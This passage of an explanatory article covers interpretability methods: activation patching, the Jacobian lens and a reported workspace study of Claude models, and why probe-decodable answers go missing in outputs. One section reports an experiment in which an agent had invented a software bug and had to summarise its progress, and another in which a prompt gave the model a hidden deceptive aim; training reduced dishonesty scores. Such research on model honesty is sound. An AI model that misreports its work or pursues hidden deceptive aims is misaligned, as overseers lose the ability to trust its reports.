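A tester who removed only one state at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both states shows that at least one matters, but gives the same result in the two cases. The last row distinguishes the cases by removing A while holding B at its normal value. If B is a backup, this prevents it from taking over, so the margin falls. In the overdetermined case, B was already carrying the finding and still is, so the margin does not fall.

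When either of two sources is sufficient on its own, it makes sense to say that the model uses both, even though removing just one has no effect. Changing the finding throughout the report changes both sources, and so changes the answer. The direction of the patch also matters here. Patching A from the worn-seal run into the clogged-filter run would raise the margin from −1.0 to 3.0, a recovery of 1. Patching A in the opposite direction would change nothing, because B would still carry the worn-seal finding.

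Ten candidate states form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible sets, so testing every combination is rarely practical. A tester can instead remove all ten and, if the margin falls, restore them one at a time to see which are sufficient to raise it again. Removing ten states does more general damage than removing one, so the tester should compare the result with the effect of removing ten other states of similar size that are unlikely to carry the finding.

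## Testing whether information is available for report and reasoning

Suppose editing one internal state changes the model's answer about the broken pump from "seal" to "filter". The state carries the finding to that answer, but the model might not be able to use the finding for anything else. To learn whether the finding is broadly accessible, a tester has to check whether the model can also report it, keep it active when told to, and use it to choose a spare part or estimate a repair bill.

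People can similarly describe a plan and reason from it, but they can't describe the muscle adjustments that keep them upright. *Access consciousness* means that information is available for reasoning, speech and action, regardless of what the person feels. Global workspace theory proposes that specialised brain processes work separately until a piece of information enters a workspace that many of them can read.

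In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a counterpart in Anthropic's Claude models. They studied what the information does and took no position on whether the models experience anything.

### The Jacobian lens

Their method looks for directions in the internal states that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either now or later. A small change to the state h at layer ℓ and position t spreads through the later layers, and attention carries it to later positions. The Jacobian, written ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), is a table of numbers that gives the resulting change in the final state at position t′. For each layer, the researchers average these tables:

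J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t.

They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read a state, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's own final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h)),

where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix that turns final states into logits. The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary, called the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens.

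The average separates a general readiness to produce a word from the use that one prompt makes of a state. Suppose a small push along one direction changes two later logits by these invented amounts:

| Prompt | "seal" | "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| Second | +0.9 | −2.0 |
| Third | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | +1.0 | 0.0 |

In the first prompt alone, this looks like a direction for "Tuesday". Across all three prompts, only the effect on "seal" remains. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's readout directly to intermediate states, as if J(ℓ) changed nothing. It works well in late layers but often produces noise in earlier ones.

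The lens assigns each token its own direction, or J-lens vector. The *J-space* is the set of states that a tester can build by adding up a few of these vectors:

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every c at least 0 and k usually no more than 25.

Without a limit on k, sums could produce almost any state, because the vocabulary has more tokens than a state has numbers. With three arrows in a plane and k = 1, the J-space would be only the three rays along the arrows. A state's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to that state, and it typically accounts for less than 10% of the variation in Claude's states.

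The researchers test whether a word's direction matters by swapping its coordinate with another word's. If a state has a coordinate of 3.0 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", the edit changes them to 0.2 for "spider" and 3.0 for "ant", and leaves the part of the state at right angles to both directions unchanged.

### Putting information into words

In the simplest test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model answered "Soccer". Swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to "Rugby". This result is partly built into the method, which selects directions by their effect on the output.

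A better test is whether the rest of the state could have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's state after the prompt "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the variance. They repeated the swaps with each part, scaling all edits to the same size. The new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part and 5% when they swapped the remainder.

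Scaling the two parts to equal size favours the J-space part, because it makes that part about four times as strong relative to the remainder as it is in the original vector. The result shows that the J-space directions have more effect for their size, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its original strength.

In a second test, the model read that someone might have implanted a thought in its internal states, and had to say what it detected. Adding the "lightning" vector while the model read the question led it to report lightning at the right point in its reply, and not before. So the vector made the word available without forcing the model to produce it. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the added concept in most trials when the vector was added at the most effective strength.

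This ability depended on a small group of attention heads. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best relay J-lens vectors between positions, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not lower it. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

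### Holding information on instruction

The next experiments tested whether an instruction can put information into the J-space. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", "orange" ranked first in the lens at several layers in the middle of "crookedly". When it had to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared in the lens, followed by "seven" at later layers, although neither word was in the sentence it wrote.

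The concept almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt didn't mention it, but this is a weak baseline because the instruction also names the concept. Mentioning the concept without any instruction put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it increased its presence only a little. When the model was told not to think about the concept, it appeared about as often as it did after a bare mention. Prompts that described the concept as irrelevant to the task provide better evidence of control, because they lowered its presence well below the level for a bare mention in every model tested.

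Telling the model to imagine something also left most of its representation unchanged. An instruction to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python moved "python" much higher in the lens. The researchers also removed the J-space component from a linear probe for the programming language. The instruction hardly changed this probe's score, while real Python code changed it strongly. They found the same contrast for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters.

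### Reasoning with information that never appears in the text

A prompt that tests reasoning has to require a step that the model doesn't write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider. "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

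Swapping the "spider" vector might change the answer directly, because that vector might contain some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers' vectors instead. Swapping the animals worked best at an earlier point in the model than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is what we would expect if the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

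They also built a representation of each hidden step without the lens, by averaging the states from different prompts that imply the same step. The J-space part of this representation changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the hidden step's J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. They conclude that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space.

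However, holding those coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in the J-space at full strength. That signal might override the remainder even if the remainder can affect the answer independently of the J-space. Setting the J-space coordinates of both concepts to a neutral value would help to show whether the remainder is being overridden or has no independent effect.

The researchers also used training to test the link between report and reasoning. If both depend on the same representations, changing what a model would say about its situation should change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task with questions such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained it only on the replies. They then tested it without such questions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress.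 The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the untrained model at 0.25, so the improvement from training depended on those vectors. On a second test, where the prompt gave the model a hidden deceptive aim, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing a separate set of 63 vectors chosen for that test raised it only to 0.23, so part of that improvement must have come from something other than those vectors.

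### One representation, several tasks

If the information is available for general use, the same edit should work whatever the question. Swapping "France" for "China" made Sonnet 4.5 answer with China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question for each category, such swaps produced the new answer 76 times. Doubling their strength raised this to 101.

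Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The swap tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the lens. The model might process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it along directions that the J-lens doesn't capture.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the successful swaps show the model uses one shared representation of the country, because an edit would have affected at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy for each kind of question. But the researchers applied the swap at every position and across a band of layers, so it would have changed all the copies if they shared a format. The experiment is evidence that different computations can read the same kind of signal,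 but not that they read it from one place.

### Information that serves only a fixed task

The most useful comparison is across several tasks that depend on the same information. Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language was clear from the text but never named. In one example, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the words of the question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
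|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks, but it affected the answer in only the first two. A J-lens reading, like a probe's score, is therefore evidence that the model has the information, but not that it uses it.

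The swap left the words of the passage untouched, so the model could still have recognised them as Spanish when it continued the text. A second experiment avoided this problem by applying the swap everywhere. The model read text with line breaks at a regular width. To continue the text, it had to track how many characters each line contained.

While the model continued the text, almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and an edit that mapped counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same edit changed the answer to 65. When the model was asked for the first letter of the count, the edit changed its answer from F to S. The model had the count in every case, but the count entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or do something further with it.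 The pattern held across 11 passages.

A task can also need J-space information at one stage but not another. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early layers of the J-space's range barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the country, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different one. Removing the vector from the late layers made "France" less likely in both cases.

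### What suppressing the J-space impairs

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the state's components along them. They kept the components for any of the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not simply delete the answer. They tested light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers, on 14 tasks.

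| Nearly unchanged, even with heavy suppression | Reduced to well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Questions that require two facts in sequence |
| Finding an answer in a supplied passage | Trivia questions without a passage |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising and translating |
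| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

Heavy suppression reduced accuracy on the two-fact questions almost to zero. It had much less effect on most next-token predictions in ordinary text. Performance on school maths problems fell far less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced information that it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

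Gurnee and colleagues interpret the contrast as one between flexible and automatic processing. Another possible reading is that the J-space matters more for recall than for recognition. In the tasks on the left, the model chooses from a few options or copies from a passage, while in those on the right it has to produce an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, but the drop on trivia questions shows that recalling some facts does involve it. Asking the same questions with and without answer options would help distinguish the two readings.

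"Automatic" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the result. The researchers suggest that one could call a task automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict in advance whether a given task will need the J-space.

Suppression also made the model describe its own processing in flatter, more mechanical language. It had the same effect when the model described an imagined person waiting for bad news. Suppression therefore changes a style of description that the model can apply to anyone, so the effect isn't evidence that the model has experiences.

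### What the lens misses

The J-lens has vectors only for single-token concepts, so "blackmail", which takes more than one token, shows up as the fragment "black". To cover longer words, the researchers built a *template lens* from the model's average state just before each of about 12,700 words would appear. Swapping its vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors for fragments of the names could not produce this change.

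A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate, so a reading of "pump", "seal" and "worn" doesn't show which pump has the worn seal. In the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether verbalisable information is absent there or present in a form the lens can't read. They regard the J-space as an approximate and incomplete picture of whatever workspace the models have.

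The number of active vectors also doesn't equal the number of ideas. A typical state had about 25 active vectors, but many represented similar ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at a time across all layers, and one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared after it had read the first few, including those it hadn't read yet.

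Most of the main experiments used Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, includes one in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Comparison with the human workspace

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, contributed *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) to the same collection. They call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They see close parallels with the theory in the J-space's limited capacity, its role in report, and the fact that many parts of the network can read it.

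They also list differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace through *ignition*, a sudden jump in activity that settles on one interpretation of an unclear stimulus. They proposed testing for ignition by presenting a stimulus at graded strengths, such as an image at varying contrast. Gurnee and colleagues instead blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the J-space part of the state was usually close to one country or the other. The rest of the state also switched, only slightly later and less sharply, so ignition of this kind isn't unique to the J-space.

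Competition between contents was also weaker than in people. The model could hold two concepts at once with little loss. When it held a concept while doing mental arithmetic, the answer reached the top of the lens in 72% of trials, down from 95%. Dehaene and Naccache think it is unclear whether these limits resemble human ones. They add that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations, and none of the self-sustaining activity that continues in a resting brain.

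Another of their proposals would suit many models. People seem to need conscious access to learn a connection between two events separated by a gap, but not between events that overlap. An equivalent test for a language model uses sequences in which the first word, such as "violin", determines the last, such as "river", with a varying number of other words (sometimes none) in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word only when there was a gap.

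Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of information is just having it in the workspace. On that view, Claude has many of the features that would suggest some degree of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the functional similarities exist.

### Descriptions in full sentences

Other tools turn an internal state into sentences, which can express relations that a list of words can't. Some insert the state into a prompt and let the model describe it. Others train a second model to answer questions about it. A *natural-language autoencoder* trains two models together, one that writes a description of the state and one that reconstructs the state from the description.

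A describing model can produce a fluent description from its own knowledge. If a state shows only that the text is about a failed pump, the describer might write "worn seal" because worn seals are a common cause of failure. The tester needs to change the finding in the report from a worn seal to a clogged filter and check that the description changes to match. The tester can also give a describer the report without the state. If its answers are just as good, a describer can pass that test without any information from the state beyond what the report contains. To test stored information, the tester can train the target model on invented facts that the describer has never seen.

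Gurnee and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's describer can also include false details that the second model learns to use in reconstructing the state, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. They built an alternative, the *oracle lens*, in which the reconstructing model is fixed before the describer is trained. They expect the oracle lens to produce fewer false details, though it reconstructs much less of the state.

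Training can also make a lens miss intermediate steps. The *tuned lens* is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. It does this better than the other lenses, but its training doesn't reward it for reporting the steps that lead to the output. For a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on identifying Mars, it reported "red" from layer 38 onwards on the 100-point scale, while the J-lens ranked "Mars" top before it ranked "red" top. On two of six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the tuned lens found almost none of the steps.

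In the early layers, the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from a constant that it adds to every state. This constant reflected which outputs are common and contained no information about the input. A tester can detect this problem by giving a readout tool states from unrelated prompts and checking how much of its output stays the same.

The researchers also compared the J-lens with an autoencoder in an audit. An automated investigator used one or the other to assess 18 claims about the internal processing of Claude Opus 4.6. The J-lens did about as well as the autoencoder in four of six cases. But the answer key came from earlier autoencoder results, so any errors in those results would count as correct answers.

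The autoencoder and the J-lens disagreed about a case in which a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those positions. Either the J-lens missed the information or the autoencoder's output was wrong. Replacing "vodka" with "whisky" and leaving the earlier text unchanged would show whether the Russian reply depends on that word. If the model still answered in Russian, the tester could patch the states at the earlier positions to see whether they contribute.

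## Finding where a decodable answer is lost

Suppose a small model answers "seal" for all 200 pump reports in a test, although half of them give a clogged filter as the cause. A linear probe on the model's internal states identifies the right cause in 95% of them, so the states contain information about the cause that the answers don't reflect. Only a few steps of arithmetic separate the final state from the answer, so a tester can check how much of that information remains after each step.

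### Four scores on the same trials

The model computes the logits from the final state and the margin from the logits, and if it has to choose between the two answers, it gives "seal" when the margin is positive. By the data-processing inequality, information about the finding can disappear at any of these steps but can't come back. The tester compares four scores on the same new reports:

- the AUC of a probe trained on the internal state
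- the AUC of a classifier trained on the logits of all candidate answers
- the AUC of the margin, which needs no training
- the accuracy of the answers

The classifier should take only the logits of plausible answers as input. A vocabulary has far more tokens than a state has dimensions, so the logits of the whole vocabulary usually determine the normalised final state completely. The comparison would then show no loss of information.

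Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for uninformative answers: a misplaced threshold, a misaligned readout and absent information. A state with two numbers can illustrate all three. The margin is u·h, where h is the final state and u is the readout's vector for "seal" minus its vector for "filter".

| h: worn seal | h: clogged filter | u | Margin: worn seal | Margin: clogged filter | Diagnosis |
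|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | (1, 1) | 6 | 4 | Misplaced threshold |
| (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | (0, 1) | 5 | 5 | Misaligned readout |
| (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | (−1, 1) | 4 | 6 | Misaligned readout, reversed |
| (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | Absent information |

The model always answers "seal" because every margin is positive. If the threshold is misplaced, moving it from 0 to 5 corrects all the answers. If the readout is misaligned, a probe can still read the finding from the first number in h, but no threshold on the margin separates the reports correctly. If the information is absent, both the probe and the threshold fail.

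These comparisons depend on computing the logits correctly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) reports an error in an earlier version of the study. Common software returns the final state already normalised, and the earlier version normalised it again. Logits rebuilt from that state gave the same top token as the model on only 16–88% of prompts, depending on the model. After the correction, they gave the same top token on 96–100%. A tester should check that rebuilt logits match the model's top token before concluding that the readout loses the answer.

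### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues gave models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, with YES or NO as the answer. Each of 600 arguments appeared twice, once with its valid conclusion and once with a version made invalid by one edit, for 1,200 items in total. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every item and so scored exactly 50%. Probes tested on logical structures that were not in their training data scored much better.

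| Measure | 0.6B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In the 0.6B model, valid conclusions usually had a higher margin for YES than invalid ones, but every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold of about 2.9 and tested it on logical structures they had not used to fit it. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without changing the model.

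No threshold could have done much better. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions have normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of 1.71 and a best possible accuracy of about 80%. The probe reached 89.8%, so the misplaced threshold accounts for about 31 points of the 40-point accuracy gap between the model and the probe. The other 9 come from information that the probe could decode but the margin didn't contain. In the larger models, the threshold was close to the right place, and the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost as well as the probe did.

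Setting the threshold doesn't require labelled examples. Using the median margin also gave 81.0% accuracy, although this relies on knowing that half the conclusions are valid. But the threshold is specific to the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold from one phrasing of the question to another, accuracy ranged from 63% to 83%.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect to the new threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly shifted the margins rather than helping the model tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve. The reasoning probably added computation as well as moving the margin.

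To see how often the threshold was the problem, Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a relevant meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). The other 30 used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for valid and "A" for invalid. With one order of these options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. Fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%, as expected for a reversed ranking.

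A probe still scored 0.817 when the premises were removed, because many invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. The high probe score therefore doesn't mean that the model had checked all the logic. The premises mattered most when the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. On those items, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

The maze task removes this shortcut, because a proposed final position alone does not show whether it is correct. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was very little information to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the states contained a modest signal and the margin reflected less than half of it. A 1.7B model had the threshold problem on the maze task.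 Its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. They tested artificial tasks on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and other tasks can give a different result. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) found that in Qwen3.5 base models, probes at the answer position performed much better than even the best direction for reading the answer labels from the logits. Scores for complete answer strings were the least informative.

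### Why a wrong answer can have informative logits

Comparing a probe only with the final answer can make it seem that the readout has discarded information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample. Let the right label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's final state be Z itself. The logits for the two answers are

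(0, Z − 2).

The second logit, for answer 1, is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. It is always lower than the first, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the state gets Z right in every case the model gets wrong, but so does a classifier that uses the second logit. The logits therefore still determine Z, and the model would always be right if it answered 1 whenever the second logit was above −1.5.

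The example also shows why a probe's accuracy on errors alone can mislead. Every error occurs when Z is 1, so a classifier that always answered 1 would be right about all the errors without reading the state. Similarly, a classifier that always answered NO would be right about every error that Qwen3-0.6B made on the logic items. This shortcut is weaker with more than two candidates, but the probe's score still doesn't show what the logits contain. In Karim and colleagues' test, where a probe scored 74% on wrong answers, the logits may therefore also have identified the right word.

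Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, really loses a decodable answer. Each prompt assigned a word to each of six items, added distracting text and asked for the word belonging to one item. They trained one classifier on the model's final state and another on the logits of 25 candidate words, then compared the classifiers' log loss on 250 prompts with new wording. Log loss is lower when a classifier gives the right word a higher probability.

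| Stage of training | Wrong answers | Log loss from logits minus log loss from state | 95% interval | Accuracy: state | Accuracy: logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 232 | −1.811 | −2.053 to −1.564 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Step 143,000 | 193 | −0.007 | −0.179 to 0.162 | 14.0% | 18.1% |

A positive difference would suggest that the state contains usable information missing from the logits. There was no sign of this on the wrong answers at either stage. But this is weak evidence that the logits kept all the usable information, because both classifiers performed badly. Picking one of the six words in the prompt at random would be right 16.7% of the time. The classifiers had only about 20 training examples for each word and also had to generalize to the new wording.

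A different probe on the same final version of the model recovered the right word in 95.3% of the model's errors. It used a different set-up and read a layer chosen in advance on separate data, so the two results are not directly comparable. Elsewhere in the study, probes on the final layer were up to 32 points less accurate than those on the best layer. Some information may therefore become harder to read before it reaches the final state, in which case neither the logits nor the threshold causes the loss. The later layers could also store the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

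A second task, which gave a clearer comparison, required six models to track a variable's value through Python programs. Probes often recovered the right value when the models gave a wrong one, but the probe did not do better than the model's own logits in any of the six.

### Questions with many possible answers

An open question has no fixed pair of answers, so it has no single threshold to move. Ruscio and Thompson asked eight models 500 short factual questions each and measured the margin between the first token of the right answer and its strongest rival. They split each margin into the part that the average final state across all questions would give and the part that comes from how this question's state differs from that average. The average state tends to favour common tokens, so a rare name can need a larger second part to score highest.

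They then increased the part of the final state that points towards the right token until it matched the typical level in correct answers. In most of the models, this made the right token rank first in the majority of failures. Most of the complete answers were still wrong, so a correct first token is not enough to count an answer as recovered. The edit requires knowing the right answer, so it shows how much support that answer lacked, not whether the model could have found it. Removing the direction associated with common tokens changed some choices but rarely produced the right one.

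Better evidence comes from facts that a model could recall with one prompt format but not another. Copying late internal states, or the outputs of late feed-forward layers, from the successful prompt into the failing one increased support for the right token. This suggests that those layers contribute information specific to the fact, and that one format elicits this information better than the other.

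### Answers that rank the cases backwards

Laubrock found failures that no threshold can explain when asking models whether German texts had a human or an AI author. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The study compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions.

Laubrock describes the task with the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, a person uses cues to judge something they can't observe directly, such as a stranger's mood from their voice. The judgment can fail because the cues are uninformative or because the person interprets them wrongly. Laubrock adds a second lens for language models, so that the first turns the cues in a text into an internal state and the second turns that state into an answer. A probe tests the first lens, while the model's answer depends on both.

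Probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Much of this information was in the choice of words, since a classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats.

The answers were much worse, and many had a d′ below zero. For example, the post-trained Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means that in a random pair of one AI text and one human text, the AI text gets the higher margin for "AI" only 24% of the time. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because it affects which texts the model calls AI but not their order. Many models also had a threshold problem. In 23 of 36 conditions, they gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

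There may be no general signal of AI authorship for a model to misread, even when its ranking is reversed. Features typical of AI writing in one kind of text can be typical of human writing in another. When Laubrock trained probes on newspaper segments and applied them to the chats, the probes also ranked the texts backwards. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this set relied more on verbs. A model that looks for the same features in every text could therefore do well on some texts and worse than chance on others.

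Post-training tended to make the answers worse, though not for every model and text. With identical prompts, d′ fell by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (interval 0.11 to 0.56), and it fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. With three different prompts, the average fall was 0.29, but d′ fell with every prompt in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

Laubrock also tested how the models used a stated base rate. The prompt said that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were by AI. If the margin represents the log-odds that a text is by AI, this change should raise the margin for every text by

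ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

The base models' margins rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. In five of the six post-trained models, they rose by 3.67 to 10.93, so post-training changed an underreaction into an overreaction. The post-trained models had more extreme margins in general, which explains part of the increase. Wording also affected the result, since naming the share of human texts first reduced the rise in one model from 10.65 to 5.61.

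### Combining two versions of a model

Laubrock used *model stitching* to find where post-training had changed the judgment. This method joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. The layers fit together without conversion because a base model and its post-trained version have the same design and start from the same weights. The table shows d′ on the textbook summaries for two models before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example replies. For Apertus, the early layers are the first 8 of 32. For OLMo 2, they are the first 16 when taken from the base model and the first 6 when taken from the fine-tuned one.

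| Model | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Early base layers, later fine-tuned layers | +0.59 | −0.01 |
| Early fine-tuned layers, later base layers | −0.50 | −0.48 |

The early layers determined the score, whereas the later layers would have done so if fine-tuning had changed only the final readout. The numbers warrant some caution because two of the Apertus combinations scored well outside the range of the models they came from. Joining layers from two models can itself affect the score, although it hardly did in a control task where fine-tuning had changed little.

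Patching then showed that, at layer 16, the positions of the question and the answer cue after the text carried the change. Copying the states at these positions from one version to the other transferred the whole difference. For example, it raised the fine-tuned Apertus from −0.04 to +0.41 and lowered the base model from +0.43 to −0.42. Copying the states at the words of the text had almost no effect.

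By layer 16, however, the later positions have already drawn on the text. In Apertus, patching the text at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22–46% of the change to the base model, but in OLMo 2 it had no effect at any layer. The change in Apertus was therefore partly in how the model represented the text, not only in how it turned that representation into an answer.

Fine-tuning instead improved some models' answers about negated statements, such as the true statement "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could tell true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but some of those models answered poorly. Fine-tuning raised d′ from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest possible score, in Apertus. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly, so fine-tuning could not improve their scores.

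Another probe suggests why the base models did badly. Laubrock trained it on statements without a negation and then applied it to the negated ones, and it ranked the false ones above the true ones. It seemed to detect whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". A model whose answers followed this signal would call the statement about Bokaro false. Laubrock didn't check whether the models' answers matched the signal on individual statements.

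Fine-tuning repaired the two models in different places. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 states at the statement itself into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying the states at the statement never transferred more than 23%, while copying the layer 10 states after the statement transferred 96%. The probe on the last position had scored perfectly before and after fine-tuning in both models, so it could not show that OLMo 2 had started to represent the statement differently.

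### Changing the readout through training

Laubrock then tested whether training examples could determine how a model judges authorship. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 extra judgments about German news texts. The table shows the resulting d′.

| Extra judgments | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
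| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | +4.28 | +2.18 | +1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, random labels | +0.13 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.21 |
| Authorship, more formal texts labelled "AI" | +0.11 | −0.35 | +0.32 | −0.29 |
| Topic of the text | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers for news texts and textbooks but made them worse for the chats. Probes trained on the base model's states for the texts worked almost as well after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly changed how the model used the information.

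The model seems to have judged the chats by the features that distinguish AI news from human news, which point to the wrong answer in the chats. To check this, Laubrock applied a probe that had learned to detect AI news in the base model to the 300 chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for those trained on random labels. Classifiers based on word patterns in the news texts predicted the answers less well.

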